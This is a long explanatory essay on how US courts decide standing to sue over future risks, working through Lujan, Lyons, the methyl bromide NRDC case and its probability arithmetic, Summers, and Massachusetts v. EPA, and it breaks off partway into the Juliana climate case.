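# Risk of Future Harm and Standing to Sue in US Courts

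## What standing to sue is, and why a risk is hard to sue over

In the United States, a person who wants to sue over a danger before it causes harm must first show standing, the right of a particular plaintiff to have a court decide a particular claim. Federal judges treat standing as a constitutional requirement, and they dismiss a plaintiff who lacks it without ruling on the defendant's conduct. Plaintiffs have faced this requirement in suits over pollution, government surveillance, stolen personal data and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Courts have let some of them sue before the harm occurred, and much of the law on the subject consists of judges trying to explain which ones and why.

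The standing requirement comes from Article III, the part of the Constitution that gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies". The text doesn't define either word or mention standing or injury. Judges created the tests for standing, and the standard source for them is the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992).

### The three requirements

The Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior about projects that might threaten a listed species. In 1986 the government narrowed that duty to projects in the United States and on the high seas. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, and others sued to restore the older rule, which had also covered projects abroad. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, did not decide whether the narrower rule was lawful, because he concluded that the plaintiffs had no standing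 to challenge it.

Scalia set out three things that every plaintiff must show. The first is an injury in fact, meaning a harm to the plaintiff that is concrete, particularized, and actual or imminent. The second is traceability, meaning that the defendant's conduct causes the injury, rather than the independent acts of others. The third is redressability, meaning that the court's order would probably remedy or reduce the injury. General allegations may be enough at the start of a case, but the plaintiff needs sworn, specific facts to get past summary judgment (the stage at which a judge can decide a case without a trial), and evidence at trial.

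The adjectives in "injury in fact" carry most of the weight, so it helps to have an ordinary example of each.

- **Concrete** means real and not abstract. A broken wrist is concrete, and the bare fact that some company broke a safety rule is not. An intangible harm, such as a damaged reputation, can count if it closely resembles a harm that courts have traditionally recognised.
- **Particularized** means affecting the plaintiff personally and individually. If a restaurant gives forty diners food poisoning, each of the forty has a particularized injury, and a person who reads about it in the newspaper has none.
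- **Imminent** means about to happen. A dead oak, cracked through and leaning over the plaintiff's bedroom, threatens an imminent injury. A healthy sapling that might one day grow too tall does not.

The wildlife plaintiffs lost mainly because they could not show that their harm was imminent. Two members of the group, Joyce Kelly and Amy Skilbred, had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see crocodiles, elephants and leopards that American-backed dam projects might wipe out. Asked when she would return, Skilbred mentioned the civil war in Sri Lanka and said "Not next year, I will say. In the future." Scalia held that such "some day" intentions were not enough. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result but conceded that it might seem trivial to make the two women buy plane tickets.

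Scalia's reason for insisting on imminence sits in a footnote, and it matters more for the law of risk than the crocodiles do. Imminence is "a somewhat elastic concept", he wrote, but its purpose is to keep out injuries that are too speculative. When the date is indefinite and the plaintiff partly controls whether the harm occurs, the Supreme Court demands immediacy to avoid deciding "a case in which no injury would have occurred at all". But a risk just is a harm that may never arrive. Any suit over a risk might therefore turn out to be the kind of case that Scalia wanted to keep out, and the plaintiff has to persuade the judge that this one probably won't. (The same footnote contains the phrase "certainly impending", which the Court later applied as a test in its own right.)

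Justice John Paul Stevens thought a judge should ask how soon and how likely the damage to the species is, whereas the majority had asked when Kelly would next travel. His test would make it easier for people worried about a slow-moving danger to sue, but no other justice joined his opinion.

The other two requirements are also harder to meet when the harm is in the future. The plaintiff has to predict what other people will do, with and without the court's order, rather than trace a past injury back to its cause. In *Lujan*, the American aid agency was funding less than 10% of the Sri Lankan project, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that the project would stop, or do less damage, without that money. Scalia counted this against them too, though only three other justices joined that part of his opinion.

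A plaintiff can sometimes sue even when the harm is far off. Scalia gave the example of a person living next to the site of a proposed dam, who can sue if the licensing agency skips a required environmental impact statement, even though the dam is years from completion and the statement might change nothing. The statute gives the neighbour a procedural right that protects a concrete interest. Courts relax the usual requirements of immediacy and redress for such rights, but not for a person living at the other end of the country.

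### Damages, injunctions and the *Lyons* case

A plaintiff must show standing separately for each remedy they seek. Damages are money for harm already suffered, while an injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something in the future. An imminent and substantial risk can therefore support an injunction but does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2021) noted in its summary of a later case about credit files.

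So a person who is at risk but not yet harmed will usually ask for an injunction. Even someone the defendant has already hurt may find one hard to get, as the Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) shows.

On October 6, 1976, Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons, a 24-year-old Black man, for a burned-out taillight. By his uncontradicted account, he obeyed the officers and complained that the keys in his hand were hurting him. An officer then choked him until he blacked out. He came to on the ground, spitting up blood and dirt, with a damaged larynx. The police gave him a traffic ticket and let him go. Lyons sued for damages and also sought an injunction to stop the police from using chokeholds unless a suspect seemed about to use deadly force.

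The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Lyons could pursue damages but not an injunction. Justice Byron White reasoned that having been choked once did not show that Lyons would be choked again. To show that, Lyons would have had to allege that he would have another encounter with the police, and also either that Los Angeles officers always choke everyone they encounter or that the city had told or allowed them to. White accepted that officers in a large city would sometimes use the hold illegally, but he called it "surely no more than speculation" that Lyons himself would be the victim. Lyons's fear of the police did not help his case, because only the reality of the threat counted. White did not say how probable the harm would have to be.

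Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that, under the majority's reasoning, nobody can challenge the policy because nobody can show that he in particular will be choked, so the city can continue it for "as long as it is willing to pay damages". At least 16 people had died since 1975 after Los Angeles officers used the hold on them. Marshall also objected to deciding standing separately for each remedy. In his view, Lyons's live dispute with the city over the policy gave him the personal stake he needed, whatever relief he requested.

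White replied that a court could decide in Lyons's damages suit whether what happened to him was legal. He also noted that public debate had already led the city to suspend most uses of the hold. The first reply is fair when the harm leaves somebody able to sue afterwards, but it gets weaker as the harm grows.

Judges still rely on *Lyons*. In *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* the Supreme Court stayed an order that had barred immigration agents from detaining people around Los Angeles without reasonable suspicion. The Court gave no reasons, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that under *Lyons* the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction (Brett, 2026, *Lyons, Remedies, and the Fourth Amendment in Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*).

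### Standing is not the merits

Standing determines whether a person may sue. If they may, the judge decides the merits of the case under another body of law. In a suit over a dangerous activity, that might be negligence (a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm) or nuisance (an unreasonable interference with someone's use of land). Suppose a man stores dynamite in his garage. The family next door probably has standing, because an explosion would hit them first, but they could still lose if he stores it safely. A campaigner in another state might have an excellent argument that the storage is unreasonable but lack the standing to make it in court.

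Lyons's position was similar to the campaigner's. The trial judge had found that the police choked him without provocation, and that using the holds where nobody faced death or serious injury was "unconscionable in a civilized society". Lyons still lost the injunction. Standing "in no way depends on the merits", as the Supreme Court said in *ASARCO Inc. v. Kadish* (1989), quoting an earlier case.

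In practice the line is less clear than that. Lyons lacked standing because he had shown no real or immediate threat of future injury. White added that even with standing, Lyons would have been denied an injunction for the same reason, since a judge may grant one only to prevent irreparable injury.

### What the doctrine is for, and how old it is

Judges mostly justify standing by the separation of powers, which the Supreme Court treated as the doctrine's single basis in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit-file case. On this view, courts exist to decide the rights of individuals, and if anyone could sue over any breach of the law, judges would end up supervising the whole government, a job that belongs to Congress and the President. Courts therefore reject generalized grievances, which are complaints about how the law or society is run that the plaintiff shares with the public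 at large. *Lujan* involved a provision that let "any person" sue over violations of the Endangered Species Act, and Scalia held that even Congress could not turn the public's interest in lawful government into a private right to sue.

Kennedy was less strict and thought Congress could define new injuries and new chains of causation, as long as it identified the injury and tied it to the people entitled to sue. That leaves some room for a statute that lets people sue over a new kind of danger.

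The other justification is that people with a personal stake are supposed to argue harder and bring the judge real facts. Scalia put the requirement bluntly in a 1983 article: "What's it to you?" The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy noted that the Court has since adopted that question. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court gave a related reason, that the injury requirement screens out people who have only a moral, ideological or policy objection to government action.

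The separation-of-powers argument fits suits against the government better than suits between private parties. Scalia said only that the concrete-injury requirement must hold "in suits against the Government, at least". In *TransUnion*, the Court later enforced that requirement against people suing a private company.

Critics say the modern standing test is newer than it sounds. The Federal Judicial Center's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2020), a history from the federal courts' research agency, traces the Supreme Court's case law on standing back only to about the 1920s. In those early decisions, the Court asked whether the common law or a statute gave the plaintiff a right to sue. Justice William O. Douglas introduced "injury in fact" in a 1970 opinion. Sunstein (1992), in *What's Standing After Lujan?*, argued that courts in England and early America had clearly accepted suits by strangers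 with no injury of their own, and that the modern view of Article III had no support in text or history. Sunstein (2022), in *Injury In Fact, Transformed*, wrote that Douglas had made the test up "out of whole cloth", apparently borrowing it from a 1955 law review article.

The historians disagree about whether the 1970 test made it easier or harder to sue. Sunstein says Douglas meant to let more people sue, while the Federal Judicial Center says the test made challenges to regulators substantially harder. Both could be right if Sunstein is describing the test's aim and the Center its effect. In *The Structure of Standing* (1988), William Fletcher complained of the "apparent lawlessness" of many standing decisions, and *Abandoning Standing* (2014) cites his complaint as part of a lasting consensus that the doctrine is a mess.

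On the other side, Pincus, Parasharami and colleagues (2022), writing for the legal arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argue that courts already required concrete harm at the founding. Even if they are right, that doesn't show that courts also required future harm to be imminent. But the Supreme Court restated the injury test in 2024, and plaintiffs in federal court must meet it however old it is.

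### State courts make their own rules

Article III governs only the federal courts. *ASARCO* began when taxpayers and a teachers' association sued in an Arizona court over a state law on mineral leases, claiming that it cost the state's school fund millions of dollars. Kennedy, writing for four justices on this point, thought a federal court would have dismissed the suit at once, since nobody could say whether more money for the fund would lower taxes or raise salaries. He also refused to add the taxpayers' chance of a benefit to the teachers' chance, writing that standing is not "a kind of gaming device" that plaintiffs can beat by pooling remote claims.

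The Arizona courts had heard the case anyway, and the Supreme Court held that they were free to, even though the dispute turned on federal law. White had likewise written in *Lyons* that states may let their own courts issue injunctions that a federal court could not. The Supreme Court may still review a state-court win, though. The mining companies that lost in Arizona could take the case there because the judgment threatened their leases, which gave them an injury of their own.

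## Putting a number on a small risk: NRDC v. EPA

In *Lyons*, White never said how probable a harm has to be before someone can sue to prevent it. In 2006, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules, had to address that question using actual figures. It ruled twice in the same case, less than six months apart, and reached opposite results.

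The case was about methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. The gas also damages the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation, and more exposure to that radiation causes more skin cancer and cataracts. A treaty called the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the treaty's members agreed on. For 2005 they allowed the United States 7,659 metric tons of new production, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised all of it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with about 490,000 members, sued. It argued, among other things, that the EPA should have subtracted existing stockpiles.

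An organisation can sue on behalf of its members only if at least one of them would have standing to sue individually. NRDC therefore had to show that the extra gas threatened at least one member with an injury in fact. It easily met the two other conditions for suing on its members' behalf.

### One death in 12,000 years

NRDC's expert, Sasha Madronich, estimated that the exemption would cause more than 10 deaths, more than 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and more than 700 cataracts. Judge Randolph, who wrote the March opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), pointed out that Madronich's model covered 145 years. He divided the ten deaths by the US population and by the number of years:

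10 deaths ÷ (293 million people × 145 years) ≈ 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year

An expert for the methyl bromide industry, which had joined the case on the EPA's side, said that even if every NRDC member were immortal, they could expect to wait about 12,000 years for the first death.

Earlier D.C. Circuit cases required a "substantial probability" of harm. Randolph did not define the phrase, but he said it meant at least a non-trivial chance, and that the chance here was trivial. NRDC replied that any increase in risk should count. Randolph answered that doubling a risk of 1 in 100 billion still leaves a trivial risk, which seems right, and he dismissed the case.

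Randolph's footnotes contain two errors. To reproduce the 12,000-year figure, he calculated the expected deaths over 100 years and then spread them over 145. Using the same period for both steps gives a wait of about 8,700 years, which would probably not have changed anyone's mind. More seriously, he wrote that an American had a 1 in 21 million chance of getting non-fatal skin cancer from the rule "over the next 145 years". But 2,000 cases among 293 million people is a chance of about 1 in 146,500 over that period. The 1 in 21 million figure is the chance per year, so he understated the cumulative risk by a factor of 145.

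### Two to four members

NRDC asked for a rehearing. The EPA's expert, Reva Rubenstein, who had built the model that both sides relied on, then told the judges that expressing the risk per year was "not practical" and that they should use a cumulative or lifetime figure. She put the lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 129,000. The expert for the industry, which also opposed NRDC in the case, put it at 1 in 200,000.

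In August the same three judges withdrew the first opinion. Randolph again wrote for the D.C. Circuit, but this time he found standing, because one could infer that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer as a result of the rule. He expressed no view on whether judges should use numbers at all. NRDC lost on the merits because Randolph held that the treaty members' later decisions about critical uses were not law that an American court could enforce.

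The risk came out some 20,000 times larger than the judges first thought because a different harm was counted over a longer period, though nothing about the ozone layer had changed. Counting over the whole period instead of per year multiplies the risk by 145, and counting non-fatal cancers instead of deaths multiplies it by another 200. Together, these changes multiply it by 29,000, which turns 1 in 4.2 billion into about 1 in 146,500, between the two experts' estimates. Winters (2013), a law review article comparing how different appeals courts treat risk, lists an objective measure first among the perceived benefits of quantification. *NRDC* is an awkward case for that benefit because, although the arithmetic was objective enough, somebody had to choose which harm to count and over how long, and those choices decided the case.

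### How the answer changes with the size of the group

Suppose each of N members independently has a chance p of being harmed. The expected number harmed is N × p. Any given member has a 1 − p chance of escaping harm, so the chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one is harmed is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 490,000 members and the industry's risk of 1 in 200,000, the expected number of cases is about 2.5, and the chance of at least one is 91%. With the EPA's risk of 1 in 129,000, the expected number is 3.8 and the chance is 98%. Randolph's "two to four" seems to come from rounding these two expected numbers. The actual number could well fall outside that range. On the industry's figure, there is a 9% chance that no member falls ill because of the rule, and only about a 60% chance that between two and four do.

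The table below keeps each person's risk at 1 in 200,000 and changes the size of the group. The last column assumes that risk is spread evenly over a 70-year life, which makes it 1 in 14 million per year.

| Members | Expected cases, lifetime | Chance of at least one case, lifetime | Chance of at least one case in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 0.0005% | 0.000007% |
| 5,000 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 0.04% |
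| 130,000 | 0.65 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 490,000 | 2.45 | 91% | 3.4% |
| 5,000,000 | 25 | nearly 100% | 30% |

Under the ordinary rule for organisations, the size of the group should not matter, because the test is whether one member could sue alone. That member's risk is 1 in 200,000 whether the group has five members or five million. If that risk is enough, almost any American could have brought this case without NRDC. Otherwise, NRDC won because it had many members, and a smaller group with the same complaint could gain standing by recruiting more. The second opinion does not settle which reading is correct. Randolph wrote that "this risk" was sufficient, but then supported the point with the number of members who would fall ill.

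Scalia's reason for requiring imminence in *Lujan* does, however, give some support for counting the group. He wanted to avoid deciding a case in which no injury would ever have occurred. If that is the concern, the relevant number is the chance that at least one plaintiff is hurt, and a 91% chance largely addresses it. But the rest of standing doctrine concerns the risk to a particular person.

The formula also assumes that the members' risks are independent, which is roughly true of skin cancers. It would not be true of a dam above a town with a 1 in 200,000 chance of bursting and drowning everyone. The chance that at least one plaintiff drowns would be 1 in 200,000 whether one resident sued or all of them did. Adding plaintiffs would raise the expected number of deaths among them, but it couldn't raise the probability of harm to 91%.

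The second opinion seems clearly better on annual versus lifetime risk. NRDC was challenging a single decision to allow a single quantity of gas, and a court could prevent the resulting cancers, whenever they appear, only by stopping the gas from being released. So the natural unit is all the harm that the decision would cause. Any risk looks trivial if divided finely enough (the risk in *NRDC* would be about 1 in 5 billion per day). An annual figure helps show how soon the harm will arrive, but Randolph had conceded even in his first opinion that the chance of a future cancer is not "imminent" in that sense.

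### The retreat: tyre pressure

The D.C. Circuit began to back away from NRDC v. EPA within a year. After Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres in 2000, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require a dashboard warning for badly under-inflated tyres. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, thought the resulting rule was too weak, partly because the light could take 20 minutes to come on and the system did not have to work with every replacement tyre. It argued that a stricter rule would prevent injuries to several hundred Americans a year, including some of its members.

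Kavanaugh, who later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion*, wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). He accepted that injuries from car crashes are concrete, and that they are particularized however many people suffer them, since each victim is hurt separately. But he saw a problem with imminence, because nobody could say which of 300 million people would crash, or when, and the odds for any one of them were remote. He relied on Kennedy's refusal in *ASARCO* to pool remote claims, and said that combining 130,000 members' claims made them no better than one.

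He worried that the argument would let almost anyone challenge almost any rule, because most regulation leaves people at slightly more risk than some stricter alternative would. He thought people injured in crashes could sue the carmaker afterwards, and that Congress could deal with a lax agency through oversight and control of its budget.

Kavanaugh wrote that he would have dismissed Public Citizen's claim under the Supreme Court's precedents alone. But he was also bound by *NRDC* and an earlier forest-fire case, and he drew a two-part test from them. The plaintiff must show a substantial increase in the risk of harm, and also a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. Doubling a risk of 1 in 100 billion fails the second part, while adding one in a million to a 30% risk presumably fails the first. Kavanaugh gave no numbers for "substantial" but said that judges must read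 it very strictly.

He also rejected the idea that the increased risk is itself the injury. He wrote that risk is "utterly abstract" and that everyone bears it equally. He also argued that treating it as an actual injury would erase the distinction between imminent harms and merely possible ones. This last point is the strongest, because every possible future harm is a present risk. The claim that everyone bears the risk equally is weaker, at least for tyres, because a courier who drives all day bears much more of it than someone who takes the bus.

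The judges gave Public Citizen a chance to supply figures, and its statistician estimated that part of the rule raised each member's lifetime risk of death by 1.2 to 8.3 in 100,000 (roughly 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 12,000). Even the low estimate was higher than the risk in *NRDC*, and the harm here was death. The same arithmetic gives 1.6 to 11 expected deaths among 130,000 members, and a 79% to nearly 100% chance of at least one death.

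Public Citizen still lost in January 2008, when the D.C. Circuit found the estimates unreliable, for fairly good reasons. The statistician had included recalled tyres, which mostly fail because of structural defects. He had also counted the 58% of cars in which Public Citizen's preferred trigger would give an earlier warning, but ignored the 39% in which it would give a later one. The court did not say whether reliable estimates of that size would have been enough for standing.

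Judge Sentelle, who would have dismissed the claim the first time, complained of a "near-merits discussion at the standing threshold" and wanted to drop "probabilistic harm" altogether. He had a point about the discussion, because the judges had examined tyre statistics in detail just to decide whether they could hear the case. But his proposal would make people wait for a crash before they could sue.

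### *Summers* and the unnamed member

In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court considered what can be inferred about individual members from facts about their group. The Forest Service had exempted small sales of fire-damaged timber, up to 250 acres each, from the usual public notice, comment and appeals, and environmental groups challenged the exemption. One member, Ara Marderosian, had firm plans to revisit a site that the Service was about to log, and the government conceded that this gave standing to challenge that sale. But the parties settled that part of the case, leaving only the challenge to the exemption itself. That challenge relied mainly on Jim Bensman, who had visited many national forests and planned to visit more.

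The justices held, five to four, that the groups lacked standing. The national forests cover more than 190 million acres, and Scalia saw a chance "but … hardly a likelihood" that Bensman would wander onto an affected parcel. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, noted that the Sierra Club alone claimed more than 700,000 members and that the Forest Service admitted it planned thousands more of these projects. He thought it unreasonable to doubt that some of the projects would affect some member. He wrote that people can know snow will fall in New England this winter without knowing the name of each town where it will land.

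Scalia called this a "hitherto unheard-of test". An organisation must identify at least one member who has suffered or will suffer harm, unless the challenged conduct affects all its members. He conceded that it was possible, "perhaps even likely", that some member met all the criteria, but held that this was not enough. So a high value of 1 − (1 − p)^N, even 91%, doesn't establish standing by itself.

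Scalia made the practical argument that judges have to check the facts, and that an organisation with thousands of injured members should have no difficulty naming one. This is fair for hikers, who know where they walk, but it doesn't work for *NRDC* because nobody can name the two to four future cancer patients. Since skin cancer has many causes, probably nobody could identify them afterwards either.

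Whether *NRDC* survives *Summers* therefore depends on what counts as the injury. If it is the added risk, every member has it, and Scalia's exception for harms that reach the whole membership might apply. If it is the cancer, as Kavanaugh's reasoning implies, NRDC would have to name a member who will develop it, which nobody can do.

### Mad cow disease and the severity of the harm

Judges in New York had already taken a more generous approach. Michael Baur, who regularly ate meat, sued to stop the Department of Agriculture from letting "downed" cattle, animals too ill to stand, into the food supply. He feared variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease that people can catch from cattle with mad cow disease. Inspectors had never found mad cow disease in the United States, though the department had tested nearly 6,500 specimens from 43 states since 1990. A trial judge dismissed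 the suit as speculative.

The Second Circuit's *Michael Baur v. Ann M. Veneman* (2003) revived the suit by two votes to one. Judge Straub reasoned that harm from dangerous food is probabilistic by nature, and that Congress had passed the food-safety laws to reduce such risks. The probability a plaintiff must show also depends on how bad the harm would be, which comes close to weighing risks by their expected harm. A modest chance of an incurable, fatal disease may suffice where the same chance of an upset stomach would not.

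The two D.C. Circuit cases are hard to reconcile with that idea. Randolph mentioned in his first opinion that the impact of an event might affect the assessment. Yet NRDC lost when he counted deaths and won when he counted non-fatal cancers, because the milder harm was more common. Kavanaugh asked Public Citizen about the risk of "death, physical injury, or property loss" as if minor car damage and death required the same probability.

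Straub limited *Baur* to food and drug safety and declined to decide whether increased risk counts as an injury in general. The case was also at its earliest stage, so the judges had to accept Baur's allegations as true, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing agency rules directly and wanted evidence at the outset. In *Animal Legal Def. Fund, Inc. v. Aubertine*, a New York court later read *Baur* as a case about possible exposure to an undisputedly dangerous contaminant, and noted its warning that such claims are "potentially expansive and nebulous."

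Judge Pooler dissented, arguing that the majority might as well let any citizen sue NASA for not doing enough to stop meteorites from hitting the Earth. She considered such a suit absurd, and Randolph quoted her approvingly in the first *NRDC* opinion. But if the required probability falls as the harm gets worse, the suit is less absurd, because a large enough meteorite would kill a great many people.

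## A risk that everyone shares: Massachusetts v. EPA

The harms in *NRDC* and *Public Citizen* would have affected a few people whom nobody could name in advance. Climate change, by contrast, will probably harm nearly everyone to some degree, so a plaintiff can easily point to a harm but may struggle to show that it is personal to them.

In 1999, a group of 19 private organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for air pollutants from new vehicles if it judges that those pollutants may endanger public health or welfare. The EPA refused in 2003, saying that the Act did not allow it to regulate greenhouse gases and that doing so would be unwise even if it could. Massachusetts, 11 other states, local governments and environmental groups challenged the refusal. Ten states supported the EPA.

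The D.C. Circuit judges split on standing. Randolph, who would write both *NRDC* opinions the following year, avoided the question and ruled for the EPA on the merits. Sentelle saw only a harm to "humanity at large", while Tatel thought Massachusetts could sue over its coast. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Tatel, five to four, in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Stevens, whose looser approach to imminence had won no other vote in *Lujan*, wrote the majority opinion, and Kennedy joined it. The Court also ruled for Massachusetts on the merits, holding that greenhouse gases are air pollutants and that the EPA had to justify its refusal under the Act.

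### The coastline

Only one plaintiff needed standing, and Stevens concentrated on Massachusetts. According to evidence that the EPA had not contested, warming raised the world's seas by 10 to 20 centimetres during the 20th century, and the water had begun to cover the state's coastal land. Massachusetts owned much of that land, including about 53 coastal parks, beaches and wildlife sanctuaries. Its witnesses predicted that a significant fraction of the coastal property would be lost to flooding, at least temporarily. They discussed a possible loss of 14 acres per mile of coastline by 2100, and repair costs of hundreds of millions of dollars.

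Stevens was therefore dealing with an injury that had already started and would get worse, which is an easier basis for standing than a pure risk. He added that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote", was real, but he didn't have to rely on it alone.

Owning so much coast also helped Massachusetts. Nobody could say exactly which beaches would flood, and Stevens did not require the state to. A plaintiff that owns 53 places at risk can combine the chances of losing each one, because every loss falls on the same owner. Under *Summers*, decided two years later, an organisation whose members own one place each can't combine their risks without naming a member who will be flooded.

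The EPA accepted that greenhouse gases cause warming but argued that American cars contributed too little to matter. Stevens replied that US transportation emitted more than 1.7 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total. The sector alone would have ranked as the world's third-largest emitter, behind the European Union and China. He also reasoned that agencies usually tackle large problems in small steps, so barring suits over small steps would block most challenges to regulation.

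### Many victims, or an abstract grievance

The EPA argued more broadly that nobody has standing to sue over a harm this widespread. Stevens answered with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998). In that case, a group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to treat AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, as a political committee, which would have forced AIPAC to disclose its donors and campaign spending. When the FEC declined, the voters sued. The FEC argued that their complaint was a generalized grievance because every other voter lacked the same information.

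Breyer, writing for six justices, held that the voters had standing. He observed that when courts had denied standing for widely shared grievances, the harm had also been abstract, such as harm to the common concern that people obey the law. Widely shared harms are often abstract, but they can also be concrete.

The number of people affected does not determine whether an injury is concrete. If a chemical plant poisons a city's water, everyone who falls ill has a concrete injury, however many they are. If the plant's inspectors merely skip a visit, annoyance at this is an abstract grievance, whether the whole city is annoyed or only one resident.

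*Akins* is a harder case than the poisoned water because lacking a list of donors is less clearly a concrete injury than falling ill. Breyer relied on a statute that gave voters a right to the information, and on the information's connection to voting. Scalia, in dissent, saw no difference between these voters and a taxpayer whom the Court had turned away in 1974 when he wanted to know how the CIA spent its money. But one can doubt that the voters had a concrete injury and still accept Breyer's point that an injury can be concrete even when many people share it. Stevens supported that point with an older warning that otherwise "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody."

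### "Special solicitude" for a state

Stevens also wrote that Massachusetts was owed "special solicitude" in the standing analysis because it was a state. A state that joins the Union gives up some of the powers a country uses to protect itself. Massachusetts can't invade Rhode Island to make it cut emissions, and it can't negotiate a climate treaty with China. The federal government now holds those powers, and Congress had told the EPA to protect the public. In support, Stevens cited a 1907 case in which Georgia sued copper companies in Tennessee whose fumes were destroying forests and crops across the border.

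He never said which part of the standing test this solicitude relaxed, or by how much. He treated Massachusetts as a landowner when analyzing its injury, and a hotel with a private beach could have described its losses the same way, so it is unclear whether the hotel would have won.

Private plaintiffs have since had little success relying on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, including one who cited it in a suit against OpenAI over AI risk. The case's special treatment of states might be more useful to the state attorneys general who are suing AI companies, if they have to show standing in federal court. But its future looks uncertain even for states, because in *United States v. Texas* (2023) Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two other justices, suggested that lower courts should stop using it.

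### Relief that only slows the harm

Massachusetts also had a procedural right, like the neighbour of the proposed dam in *Lujan*. The Clean Air Act let the state challenge in court the EPA's rejection of the petition. A plaintiff with such a right need only show "some possibility" that winning will prompt the agency to reconsider.

A court order could help the coast only if the EPA then decided to regulate and the regulation reduced the flooding. The procedural right plainly excused Massachusetts from proving that the EPA would change its mind. Stevens wrote that regulation would "slow the pace of global emissions increases, no matter what happens elsewhere", and that this was enough even if it did not reverse global warming. He did not say whether the procedural right also made it easier for Massachusetts to show that regulation would help. Judges later disagreed about this in *Juliana*.

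Replacing the country's cars would take years, but Stevens considered the delay irrelevant given how much was at stake. In a footnote, he quoted *Village of Elk Grove Village v. Evans*, a 1993 appeals court decision: "even a small probability of injury is sufficient to create a case or controversy", provided that the relief would reduce the probability. He also cited a 1996 D.C. Circuit statement that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff has to show. Straub had used this idea in *Baur*, the mad cow case.

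This footnote gives only limited support to plaintiffs suing over a small chance of a very large harm. Stevens attached it to a point about slow remedies, in a case where the plaintiff was already losing land. In *Summers*, Scalia required a likelihood of harm, although the harm there was much milder.

### Roberts's dissent

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Scalia and Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought Massachusetts failed every part of the test. He took no position on how serious global warming was, but argued that complaints of this kind were for Congress and the President to resolve.

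He began with special solicitude, which he thought the majority had invented. Congress had given states and private parties the same right to challenge the EPA. The 1907 Georgia case was about what remedies a state could get, and nobody doubted that the fumes had caused an injury. None of the parties' supporters or the judges below had cited it, so the U.S. Supreme Court was adopting a new theory without hearing argument on it. He also noted that Stevens justified the solicitude by Massachusetts's interests as a sovereign but then relied on its injury as a landowner.

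Roberts then found, in the plaintiffs' 43 declarations, only one bare statement that warming was already raising the sea on the Massachusetts coast, and the witness who made it said that sinking land was also a significant cause. One expert predicted a rise of 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, but the computer model used to map the flooding had an average error of about 30 centimetres and a maximum observed error of 70. Roberts thought that accepting such estimates over a century made the imminence requirement "utterly toothless".

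The error figures are a good reason to doubt that any particular beach will flood, but less reason to doubt that the state will lose land somewhere, unless the model consistently underestimates the height of the ground. The objection about the time horizon is harder to answer, at least for the future losses, because if a loss in 2100 counts as imminent, it is hard to name a future loss that doesn't.

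Roberts's argument about the remedy is even better. American vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and the Act covered only new ones, so the standards would affect only a fraction of that 4%. About 80% of emissions came from other countries, where increases might far exceed the reductions from the standards. He summarized the majority's position as "Every little bit helps, so Massachusetts can sue over any little bit." The injury was lost land, and Stevens had never explained why slightly lower emissions would be likely to save any of it.

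By a rough estimate, little land was at stake. If the standards eventually cut vehicle emissions by a quarter, world emissions would fall by 1%. It is generous to assume that flooding would fall in proportion, since gases already in the air would go on warming the sea. On that assumption, the standards would save 1% of the 14 acres, or about 6,000 square feet per mile of coast, roughly a small house lot. A homeowner who lost that much would certainly have an injury. But the estimate depends on foreign governments, future technology and how the EPA would use its discretion, and Roberts was right that the majority hardly dealt with these.

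Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, called the decision "SCRAP for a new generation". In *SCRAP* (1973) the Court let an environmental group challenge a railway surcharge on the theory that it would discourage recycling and so put more litter in Washington's parks. Roberts took some comfort in the Court's "special solicitude" for states, because he expected it to keep private plaintiffs from relying on the decision.

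### *Juliana*: too large a problem for a court

Twenty-one young people, an environmental organisation and a representative of future generations sued the federal government in Oregon in 2015. They claimed a constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life", and said the government had violated it by promoting fossil fuels for over 50 years. They asked the court to order the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air.

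In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, voted two to one to order the case dismissed, but not for lack of injury. One plaintiff, Jaime B., said that water shortages had driven her from her home and separated her from relatives on the Navajo Reservation. Another, Levi D., had repeatedly fled floods at his coastal house. Judge Andrew Hurwitz, writing for the majority, held that these injuries were concrete and personal even though climate change affects everyone.

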